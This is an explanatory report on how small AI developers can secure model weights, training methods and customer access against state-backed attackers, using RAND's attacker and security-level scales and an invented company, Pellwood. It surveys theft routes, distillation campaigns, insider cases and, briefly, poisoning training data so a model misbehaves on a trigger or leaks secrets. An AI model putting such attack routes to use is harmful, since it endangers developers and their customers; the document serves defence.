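# How smaller AI companies obtain security against state-level attackers

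## State-level attackers and the scale used to measure defences

Foreign governments want AI developers' trained models, the methods for building them, and access to the customers who use them. The attackers who work for these governments belong to intelligence services, military units and state-backed hacking groups. They have their own tools, can wait years for a result and face no prosecution at home. A small AI company, meaning a developer of AI models or products with a few people to a few hundred, can attract such attackers but doesn't have the security department of a leading laboratory or a large technology firm. It has to rent, hire, share or request much of the protection it needs.

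Discussion of how much protection is enough mostly uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by Sella Nevo and five co-authors. RAND is a nonprofit research organisation with long ties to US national security work. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", from OC1 for amateur attacks to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It also defines five "security levels" for defences, SL1 to SL5, and a system at a given level should stop attacks of the class with the same number.

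### Model weights and the value of a copy

A trained model consists mainly of a long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts its data well, and afterwards they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on suitable chips.

Training a model costs far more than running it, which is most of the reason to steal its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Those prices are old, but the gap between them is what matters. A rival reproducing the weights legitimately would also need the training data, computing power and algorithmic improvements, while a thief needs only enough computing power to run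 the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which he may be able to infer from the weights.

Stealing a model also lets the thief escape the developer's supervision. A developer that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, but it has none of these controls over a stolen copy running in someone else's data centre, and it cannot get the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta and the French start-up Mistral.

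One of RAND's reasons for optimism is that frontier models, the most capable of their day, take up terabytes of storage, so an unusually large transfer might set off an alarm. This applies less to small developers. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only 14 gigabytes. Over a one-gigabit connection, it could leave the company in about two minutes, while a two-terabyte model would need almost four and a half hours. The smaller file also fits on a cheap memory stick.

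Weights are still easier to guard than algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make models better. Most people who work with a model never need to read the whole weight file, so a company can limit them to using it through an interface. Many engineers need the algorithmic insights, however, and much of that knowledge fits in one person's head. RAND later wrote a companion report about these insights, with a separate set of five security levels matched to the same five classes of attacker. A company could therefore do well on one scale and badly on the other.

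### The five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the resources available to one operation. The figures are rough upper limits, and each class includes the abilities of the classes below it.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with broad security skills | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional, opportunistic attacks | One person with broad security skills | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
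| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state institutions | About 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000, some with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

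The state-level attackers that should worry a small company begin at OC4. Besides having more money than an OC3 operation, an OC4 operation can use a state's legal cover and access to communications networks, and it can send someone to apply for a job or enter a building.

The budgets understate the difference. A private criminal who wants a way into a web browser must buy or develop one, perhaps for $500,000. An intelligence service may already have one from an earlier operation, built for another purpose, so using it on the next target costs little extra. RAND's figures give some idea of the standing investment behind such tools. US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to documents reported in the press, and estimates of North Korea's spending on cyber operations range from $400 million to $800 million.

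The classes describe operations, so the same agency can appear in several of them. It might spend years on a leading laboratory and a few weeks on a start-up. OC5 operations are rare even for the most advanced states, and a company of forty people is unlikely to be a priority target for one unless it holds something very unusual. When a state group scans the whole internet for unpatched servers, its operation is closer to OC2 or OC3, even if the group is capable of more. Ordinary defences can therefore protect a small company against some state attacks.

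Automation may be weakening the protection that small companies get from obscurity. On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI. According to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), the attackers used an AI-powered tool called Artex that can hit many organisations in rapid succession. Beijing routinely denies such allegations, and Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, attacking a minor target now takes less of an attacker's attention.

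### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are common in computer security, such as exploiting software that nobody has updated, tricking an employee into giving up a password, or finding a forgotten and poorly guarded copy of the weights. Others apply only to AI systems, such as asking a model enough questions to train an imitation of it. The list also includes wiretaps, compromised suppliers, bribery, extortion, planting a job candidate and, at the extreme, armed break-in and military takeover.

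The researchers included a vector if they found evidence of successful real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported real cases that were not public. They interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation using that technique succeeds against an average technology company with only the security measures everybody has. Each score covers one step in a theft, and an attacker usually has to chain several steps together.

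Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so only a minority are open to states alone. The other 30 are either open to lesser attackers too or out of almost everyone's reach. Closing the vectors that lesser attackers can use also helps defend against states, because states will use them too.

Defending against most categories of attack doesn't stop a determined intelligence service, however. RAND stresses that strong security against one category gives no protection against the others. For example, an attacker who fails to break the encryption can try to gain access through a cleaning contractor.

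The scores for state attackers are also less reliable than the rest. Experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's stray signals or timing) and about whether states have direct access to zero-days in bulk. A zero-day is a software flaw that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know about, so no patch exists. RAND thinks that if the scores are wrong, they probably underestimate the threat. Several of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders have to base their estimates on the operations that somebody caught.

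### The five levels of defence

RAND derived the security levels from those scores. A measure that blocks a given technique first appears at the lowest level whose corresponding attackers could plausibly use that technique. RAND then adjusted the lists of measures through rounds of consultation, partly so that the failure of one control would not cause the whole defence to fail.

SL1 is roughly the security an average technology company achieves with widely available tools, through prompt software updates, strong passwords and a second factor at login. SL2 should stop a competent professional attacker who is not trying especially hard. It typically adds encryption of the weights in storage and in transit, company-managed computers for staff, and regular penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in.

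SL3 is the first level with protections specific to the model weights. The company keeps copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, reduces the number of people who can access them, and requires staff to use interfaces that make copying difficult. It also runs a programme to detect and deter insider threats, because OC3 includes disgruntled employees. A company at SL3 should withstand attacks by a serious criminal gang.

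SL4 is the first level meant to defend against states. Its typical controls include very tight limits on connections to the machines that hold the weights. They also include confidential computing, in which hardware keeps data encrypted and isolated even while in use, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. SL5 adds completely isolated networks for research and training, physical caps on how much data can leave, purpose-built modules that run a model without releasing its weights, and demanding requirements for the building.

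Some of this equipment is not ready to buy. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what the field should work on. Confidential computing for key AI components came fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module for weights came eighth. The paper also warns that no company can address the threats from nation-states alone. Reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development, along with massive investment, according to a rough estimate in a summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

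The five-year figure is a guess, because nobody has publicly finished the work. The ranking also has a weakness, since three members of the Gekker team work for Irregular, a security firm that sells testing and audits to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that firm's market, and RAND had it independently peer reviewed for that reason. Five years is also a poor guide for a small company, which has fewer systems to secure but perhaps only one person to do it, and cannot commission special hardware. At SL5, even a large firm has little commercial reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public.

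### Where the largest laboratories stand

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. According to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify this.

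Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council at the White House and has researched the two developers' practices, made the same judgement under her own name. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) quotes her as telling the newspaper that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the laboratories could do much more and that governments should require it. RAND thanks Neuberger among the experts who contributed to its 2024 report, so she is not a fully independent judge of the scale's usefulness, but it also thanks Jason Clinton, who was Anthropic's security chief at the time.

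Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to Anthropic's systems. According to AsiaOne, the company also said that it limits what it publishes about its controls so as not to help attackers. An outside assessor cannot test whether an alarm works or whether staff follow a written rule, and may miss controls that the company has not disclosed. The assessor could miss failures just as easily, so the lack of access makes the rating less certain but does not show that it is too low. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

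Anthropic's own statements are better evidence than the leaked rating of whether it can stop a state. The company protects its more capable models under its own standard, ASL-3, which does not map exactly onto RAND's SL3. In 2025 Anthropic described the standard's security measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. The policy text quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, covers state-sponsored programmes, but only those using broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025. It had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats covered, but the revised version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state has compromised, according to the company's change log (Anthropic, 2026).

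Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 excludes much the same attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, the relevant appendix puts sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with nation-state attackers who chain together new zero-days. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the bar for defending against them. It expects defence to get harder because new computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences, and stealing a model's weights becomes comparatively more attractive as companies close the legitimate routes to its abilities.

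The same appendix lists ten controls that Anthropic does have. They include limits on how fast data can leave, approval by two people before anyone accesses the weights, a ban on software not on an approved list, physical security keys, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten from the public version and didn't identify which six, so a reader can't tell how well the controls work in practice.

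This is good evidence that Anthropic does not claim to stop a targeted state operation, and weaker evidence about its exact security level. For OpenAI, the public evidence comes from the two unnamed sources and Rosen. Neither company has shown that it has reached SL4. If the Financial Times is right, two of the world's best-funded developers had not clearly passed RAND's SL3 benchmark two and a half years after its publication in 2024.

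### What is known about smaller developers

Very little public information exists about how secure small AI companies are. No survey has rated them on RAND's scale, and few of them publish anything like a risk report. The closest to a general estimate is in the summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, which puts most AI laboratories at SL2 to SL3 but doesn't separate small developers from large ones.

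If an average technology company with commonplace tools is at SL1, as RAND's definitions suggest, then a small AI company that has never employed a security specialist probably starts there too, or at SL2 if its founders were careful and its cloud provider's default settings are good. Individual companies could be well above or below that. A ten-person firm with one locked-down cloud account may be easier to defend than a firm of three hundred with five offices and a dozen contractors. RAND also wrote its benchmarks for large frontier models that must be online at all hours, and not every small company runs one.

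A small company may have less to protect than the large laboratories and face less determined attackers, so their position does not prove that it must fail. But their position does make any promise of full protection against states hard to believe. It is more useful for a small company to work out which part of the gap it can close. Moving from SL1 or SL2 towards SL3 would shut out most criminals and the less targeted work of state groups, and would force a state that still wanted the weights to spend more, take longer and run a greater risk of discovery. Several of Anthropic's ten controls, such as security keys and two-person approval, depend more on settings and discipline than on a large staff. But if a small company gets the isolated networks and special hardware of the highest levels at all, it will get them from another organisation.

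## Deciding what to protect and from whom

A small AI company's first security task is to list what it holds and choose, for each item, the strongest class of attacker it means to stop. This costs almost nothing. Two or three security engineers can't defend everything to the same standard, and most of what a company owns doesn't need defending against a state. The company can use the list to decide where to apply its few expensive measures.

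### Taking the inventory

For each asset, the company records where every copy is, who can access it, who would want it and what would happen if they got it. A rough way to pick the attacker class is to compare the asset's value to a thief with the cost of stealing it. A rational thief wouldn't spend $5 million to steal something worth $200,000 to them. RAND assumes a budget of up to $1 million for an OC3 operation and up to $10 million for an OC4 one. The comparison works less well for states, because they already own many of their tools and want some things that have no market price, such as a dissident's messages. So the company should also ask whether any government has its own reason to want the asset.

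Companies usually put model weights first when deciding what to protect, but a small company can overestimate their value to an attacker. A government that only wants a capable general-purpose model can download one for free. A small company's weights are worth stealing for what they do better than free models, which may be a lot in a narrow field and very little elsewhere.

Training data varies more in how much secrecy it needs. Text from the public web needs none, while answers that the company paid specialists to write may have cost more than the computing did. The company has to protect the data from tampering as well as theft, because an attacker might, for instance, add examples that make the finished model misbehave when given a particular input.

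Customer data includes the documents and questions that people send to the product, and the logs that record them. Its value to an attacker depends on who the customers are. An intelligence service may be strongly interested in only one of a company's 200 customers.

A company is most likely to leave its access to customers' systems off the list. Many AI products read a customer's email, code or databases, and the supplier holds the credentials for that access. An attacker who can't break into a ministry or a bank directly can try its suppliers instead. The attacker class for this asset therefore depends on who targets the customers, and this access may be the only thing a forty-person company holds that justifies planning for OC4.

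### Algorithmic insights and their own scale

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) covers techniques for training a model, improving it after training and running it cheaply. These techniques matter because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief needs chips, data and engineers to use a stolen training method, but can then apply it to every later model. A thief without those resources could still sell the method.

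The researchers list 44 attack vectors. Of these, 38 come from the earlier report on weights and six are new: former employees, conversations that draw secrets out of staff, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside the building, surveillance from inside it, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned. The experts they consulted worried most about attacks that work through people. They also judged several vectors feasible even for an OC1 amateur, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks rely on mistakes by the defender, which a company can fix without an intelligence agency's budget.

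The main principle of defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing secrets so that one person or one hacked account exposes only some of them. For example, Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

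RAND's five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) apply the principle more strictly at each level. RAND illustrates them with an imaginary laboratory. One team there has a valuable training recipe, and Dr. Chen, a researcher on another team, needs to know how it behaves with different data.

| Level | Typical additions | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring software on key computers | She opens the full recipe in a repository that every employee can read |
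| ISL2 | Need-to-know sharing, encrypted disks, exit procedures for leavers | Her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, insider-threat programme, no personal devices | A colleague with access writes a sanitised summary, and the system logs the transfer and raises an alert |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, shielded rooms, travel rules | Two people approve the transfer, and her copy carries a hidden marker that identifies it as hers |
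| ISL5 | Isolated facilities, cleared staff, no remote work | She doesn't know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on physical media under a two-person rule |

A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its insights. The researchers give the example of a developer that chooses level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights because it thinks attackers are more interested in the weights. They let the company decide which insights to protect, but their description of what makes an insight hard to guard suggests asking whether someone could explain it in two sentences, how many people need it to do their jobs, whether outsiders can infer it from the model's behaviour, and whether it will still be worth anything in a year.

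The evidence behind the levels is limited in places. Twenty experts took part, ten of them in person, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. They mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2 but disagreed about physical measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms. Most of those from intelligence backgrounds thought these measures essential, while some from conventional cybersecurity thought them unnecessary or poor value. Small companies can't afford such rooms, so they can ignore this disagreement.

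Compartments also work poorly in small companies. Dividing twelve researchers into two groups of six would limit what an insider could take, but neither group could check the other's work, and one resignation could leave a group unable to function. ISL2 calls only for managers to share sensitive work with the people who need it. A company of this size should probably have at most one formal compartment, around its one or two most valuable methods.

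### The record of state-linked targeting

How much protection a company needs against state-level attackers depends on whether states target companies like it. The public evidence mostly concerns large companies, and the link between the attacks and a government is often weaker than headlines suggest.

In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, and it is ordinary practice when the other model's owner consents. According to the agencies, the six companies extracted billions of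 tokens through millions of requests. The agencies say the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and hid behind resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". When an American company blocked one route, their software switched to another.

The agencies name the six companies without hedging, but they write only that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", which doesn't mean the government ordered them. Some details are also doubtful. The list of models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. The error doesn't undermine the general finding, but it is a reason not to rely on the model-by-model lists.

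The agencies name variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets, all of which belong to large developers. Distillation by outsiders would work against any model that answers questions from the public, though not against one that nobody outside the company can query. A small developer can copy part of the recommended defence. NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that immediately hit their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one customer should need. That takes usage logs and a few hours of an engineer's time. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, which is riskier for a small company because a wrong guess gives a paying customer a worse product.

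The best-documented insider theft of AI secrets also happened at a large firm. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The material included details of the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

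The judge threw out all seven espionage convictions in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to the ruling quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors did point to his application to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to him, including his own start-up, but the sanctions concern trade secret theft and don't establish that a state directed it. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret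 theft*.

The case is therefore good evidence about insiders but not about intelligence services. Ding used his normal access and ordinary uploads while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him for a senior job. A small developer is exposed to the same kind of theft and has fewer people to notice a year of uploads.

Constantin mentions two other incidents at large firms: a Russian charged with stalking staff at the data-analysis company Palantir, and a hidden microphone in an OpenAI meeting room. Neither incident proves that a government was involved.

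The known cases of state-linked attackers getting into smaller firms mainly involve hiring. For several years US prosecutors have pursued a North Korean scheme in which workers take remote technology jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. In June 2025 they announced charges over one ring that had obtained jobs at more than 100 US companies. One was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, where the intruders reached files under arms-export controls. The attribution to North Korea is strong by the standards of this field because it rests on criminal investigations in which some of the scheme's US helpers have pleaded guilty. However, the scheme's main purpose is to earn wages for the North Korean government, and stealing data is often secondary.

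Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that people using false identities have applied to it for jobs, and that it expects more such applications. The passage Constantin quotes doesn't name a country, so it doesn't show that North Korea was responsible. A start-up that hires remote contractors after two video calls is easier to infiltrate this way than Anthropic.

Phishing aimed at people involved in AI has also reached small organisations, though the published cases don't include start-ups. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) describes a group that the security firm Proofpoint calls TA419. In February 2026 the hackers posed as a senior Anthropic employee and asked an analyst at a think tank for comments on the military use of Claude. From July they impersonated two former US officials. Proofpoint linked the group to China based on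 its malware, servers and choice of targets. The evidence for this link is moderate, because it rests on a private company's technical judgement that no court has tested, and China has repeatedly denied US hacking allegations. The group approached fewer than ten people, and Proofpoint thought it wanted to learn how US policy develops rather than steal technology.

None of these cases is a confirmed state break-in at an AI start-up. Such break-ins may be rare, or small companies may lack the logs to detect them and see no benefit in announcing them. The evidence supports treating fake job applicants and phishing as routine risks for any AI company. Planning for a targeted state intrusion makes sense only if a company has an asset that gives some state a particular reason to attempt one.

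### Whether partial defence is worth paying for

If the largest laboratories can't keep out a determined state, a founder may reasonably ask why a small company should try. On this view, a state that wants the weights will find a way in, nobody can recall a copied file, and the money spent on partial security could have paid for research. Some experts come close to agreeing. Opinions in the consultation for RAND's 2024 report varied widely. At one extreme was the claim that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to a top-priority state operation, and at the other was the claim that the SL3 benchmark would be enough against everyone.

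The argument wrongly assumes that a state is a single attacker with unlimited attention. By RAND's definition, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse, the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they must divide these among targets that include foreign ministries, arms manufacturers, telephone networks and chip designers. A small company therefore only has to be a worse use of a team's year than the next target, even if stealing from it is still possible.

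In its simplest form, an attacker goes ahead when *p* × *V* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of the asset to the attacker and *C* the cost of the operation. Suppose a model is worth $4 million to some agency, and stealing it would cost $500,000 with a 60% chance of success. The expected gain is $2.4 million, so the theft pays. If better defences raise the cost to $3 million and cut the chance to 30%, the expected gain falls to $1.2 million and the theft no longer pays. If the model were worth $100 million, the same defences would leave an expected gain of $30 million and wouldn't deter anyone. (All these figures are invented.)

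Partial defence also reduces the number of possible thieves since, as Faisal points out, even SL3 keeps out criminal syndicates. This matters most for a dangerous model, because a state that steals one has some reason to keep it from others, while a criminal gang might sell it to anyone or post it online.

The sceptic is right that the relevant cost is that of the cheapest route, so a company that hardens its servers but hires people without vetting them has barely raised *C*. The sceptic is also right that the cost can fall without the company doing anything wrong. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026 with the help of an Anthropic model. Defences that made an attack too expensive for a weak attacker last year may not do so now. That is a reason to recheck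 the calculation often, but not to give up on stopping weak attackers, since more of them can now do real damage.

Partial defence is therefore worth buying for most of what a small company holds. It fails for an asset that a state values at far more than an OC4 operation costs, so the company should first ask whether it needs to hold such an asset.

### Shrinking the target

The cheapest protections reduce what there is to steal. They mostly require staff time and some inconvenience, and they work against every class of attacker.

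Copies of the weights are the obvious place to begin. A training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights, in case the machines fail. If it saves one a day for two months and nobody deletes any, the company ends up with about sixty models to guard, and the last few are nearly as good as the finished one. Engineers make more copies for testing. RAND's SL2 benchmark already requires developers to keep weights only on servers, not laptops. A small company can meet that rule in about a week by deleting old checkpoints, moving the rest to one storage account and blocking downloads from it.

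Cutting the number of people with access helps more than it may seem to. Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance per year of falling for a phishing message, losing a password or taking a bribe. If these events are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 33% with 40 people and about 5% with five. The 1% is a guess, and real failures aren't independent because one good phishing message may fool several people. Still, few security products are advertised as reducing risk sixfold, and removing access only requires editing a permissions list. Former staff whose accounts are still open also count as people with access, so their accounts should close on the day they leave.

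A company that publishes a method no longer has to keep it secret. This makes sense for techniques that outsiders could infer from the product or that rivals will probably find within months. A company might also release an old model that free alternatives have overtaken. But publication can't be undone, and hostile states get the method too, so it is a bad choice for anything that would help someone build a weapon or that still gives the company a real lead.

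The most effective measure is not to hold the asset, because attackers can't steal what the company doesn't have. A company can delete customers' documents after 30 days, or process them on the customers' own machines and never receive them. It can build on a model that another developer hosts, so that it has no weights of its own to lose. It can also decide against training a model with a dangerous ability that its customers never asked for. Some of these choices reduce revenue, and relying on another developer's model brings its own risks.

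### The example company: Pellwood

Pellwood is an invented company that sells software for searching and explaining industrial firms' technical documents. It has 60 staff, including two security engineers, and spends $3 million a year on security, including those engineers' pay. This is a generous budget at $50,000 per employee, but the total is less than a third of the upper spending limit for one OC4 operation.

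Pellwood's current product uses a model that another developer published for anyone to download. Pellwood has also trained one unreleased model of its own, which runs on rented accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI computing. This model has 70 billion weights and takes up 140 gigabytes, so a thief with a one-gigabit connection could copy it in about 19 minutes. Two of Pellwood's 40 customers operate electricity grids.

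| Asset | Strongest attacker to plan for | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the unreleased model | OC3 | SL3 | Valuable to rivals and criminals, while a state could get most of the same ability from free models |
| Training recipe, which six researchers know | OC3 | ISL3 | One departing researcher could take it to a competitor |
| Other research methods | OC2 | ISL2, or publish | Rivals will probably find them within a year |
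| Training data | OC2 | SL2 | Mostly licensed manuals, for which tampering is a bigger worry than theft |
| Customers' documents | OC3 | SL3 | Criminals could use them for extortion |
| Access to the grid operators' systems | OC4 | SL4 | A hostile state may want a way into the grid |

RAND designed the SL scale for weights, so it applies only loosely to documents and access. The judgement about the weights could also be wrong. If the new model proved unusually good at finding flaws in industrial control systems, a state would have a reason to want it, and Pellwood would have to move it to OC4 or not keep it.

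The last row is the problem, because Pellwood can't reach SL4 on $3 million a year. But it can reduce what there is to steal. Its software now logs into the grid operators' document stores with passwords that Pellwood keeps. If the two customers run the software inside their own networks and let Pellwood's engineers in only for supervised repairs, a thief who breaks into Pellwood won't find passwords to those stores.

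Pellwood would still send those customers software updates, and an attacker who tampered with an update could reach the grid operators that way. Pellwood would then need to defend one build server and the cryptographic key that signs the updates against OC4 attackers. Two engineers can realistically give both strong protection, especially with specialist help.

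## What each capability costs in-house, and which to buy

Pellwood's two security engineers work about 3,600 hours a year between them. Staffing one monitoring desk day and night takes 8,736 hours a year, so they couldn't do it even if they did nothing else. Most of the capabilities that the higher security levels require also have a minimum size, which is no lower for a small company.

### What SL3 and SL4 require

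Most of the cost of SL3 and SL4 comes from seven capabilities. One of them, a hardened cluster, is a group of machines set up so that people can use the weights but can't easily copy them. RAND's benchmarks include these typical requirements:

| Capability | SL3 | SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Automatic alerts on unusual activity, and people who check samples of how staff use the weights | An alert on every communication that doesn't fit a known pattern |
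| Incident response | Qualified responders on call at all hours (already an SL2 requirement) | A security team that can overrule other departments |
| Adversary testing | An elite outside team that gets the designs, the code and employee logins | Testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services |
| Threat intelligence | At least one person with hands-on experience of state-level groups | At least ten such people |
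| Staff vetting | Background checks for everyone, and extensive screening every six months for people with access | Checks modelled on US government programmes for sensitive posts |
| Hardened clusters | Machines that do nothing except hold and protect the weights | A separate room, and hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
| Secure premises | Two locked doors or guard posts in front of the servers, and frequent sweeps for intruders | Guards on every route at all times, and no phones or laptops nearby |

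SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, each strong enough to hold if the other fails completely. SL4 requires four layers, so a company at either level pays for some protections more than once.

The problem is clearest in RAND's figures for the size of the security team. At SL3, the team should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. Five percent of headcount reaches 24 only at 480 employees, so every smaller company has the same minimum of 24, which would be 40% of Pellwood's staff. SL4 calls for about 100 security people, more than Pellwood's entire staff.

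RAND offers these numbers as a rough guide. It accepts an external team for round-the-clock response at SL2 but doesn't say whether hired specialists count towards the 24 at SL3. A small company can come near that number only if they count.

### Why a small company gets no discount

WA SOC's *Baseline for Security Operations*, from the government of Western Australia, recommends a base of two full-time analysts, plus one for every 1,000 to 2,000 staff. A department of 10,000 people would need between seven and twelve analysts, or roughly one per thousand staff. Pellwood would need two, or one per thirty staff. The rule leaves out governance roles and assumes that a central government team is also monitoring, so a company on its own would need more.

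Incident response is expensive because the company has to pay for skills it rarely uses. Few people can work out what an intruder did inside a network, and a small company may need them for two weeks in three years. If it employs them full-time, they will spend most of their time on other work and get out of practice, but otherwise it has to find them on the day of the break-in.

A permanent team of security testers at a sixty-person company would run out of new things to attack within months and would begin to miss the same flaws the engineers miss. It also wouldn't meet the SL3 benchmark, because RAND wants outsiders to do the advanced testing. The price of a test depends on the testers' skill and the complexity of the systems, so a small company may pay as much as a large one if both use the same login service and cloud platform.

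Threat intelligence means following attackers, and an analyst who tracks one country's hacking groups has to read the same reports whether the employer has 60 staff or 60,000. A small company also sees fewer attacks on its own systems, so it has less evidence to learn from.

Vetting is a partial exception, because the company pays for each background check separately. If five people can access Pellwood's weights, screening them every six months means ten screenings a year. The fixed cost is the insider-threat programme around the checks, which needs someone whom staff trust with concerns about a colleague and who can investigate discreetly. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. In a company of sixty, though, the person who investigates such a report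 probably knows the suspect personally.

Hardening a cluster is mostly engineering work, and it takes about as long for eight machines as for eight hundred. Many popular tools for debugging and studying models give full access to the weights, which SL3 doesn't allow, so engineers have to replace or restrict them. At SL4 the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because they depend on so much outside code.

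A small model makes this job harder. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take 1 gigabyte of output a month from the machines that hold the weights, which is little compared with a frontier model of a terabyte or more. But RAND warns that a thief can store each weight in four bits and still have a decent model. Pellwood's 70 billion weights would then fit in 35 gigabytes, and six researchers using their full quotas could take them all in six months. RAND also suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. For Pellwood that is 350 megabytes, or about one megabyte a day for the entire company, which its researchers would find hard to work with.

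Guards account for most of the cost of secure premises. A guard post staffed around the clock needs the same 8,736 hours a year as a monitoring desk, and it costs the same whether it protects one rack of servers or a full hall. A company that keeps no servers in its office can avoid most of this cost.

### Staffing a monitoring desk for a year

Attackers can work at any hour, so somebody has to be watching around the clock, which is 8,736 hours over 52 weeks. After holidays, sickness and training, a full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year. Keeping one analyst on shift therefore takes 8,736 ÷ 1,800 = 4.85 people, or nearly five. But an analyst investigating one alarm can't watch for the next, so a company that takes monitoring seriously needs two analysts per shift, or about ten employees in total.

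Survey data supports that number. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a report for the security training organisation SANS, put the typical security operations centre (SOC) at ten full-time staff. A SOC is the team that watches an organisation's systems and responds to alarms. The survey found that 79% of SOCs operate around the clock, although the most common size is two to ten people. Many of the smaller ones must be covering nights with a single analyst, staff on call or an outside provider.

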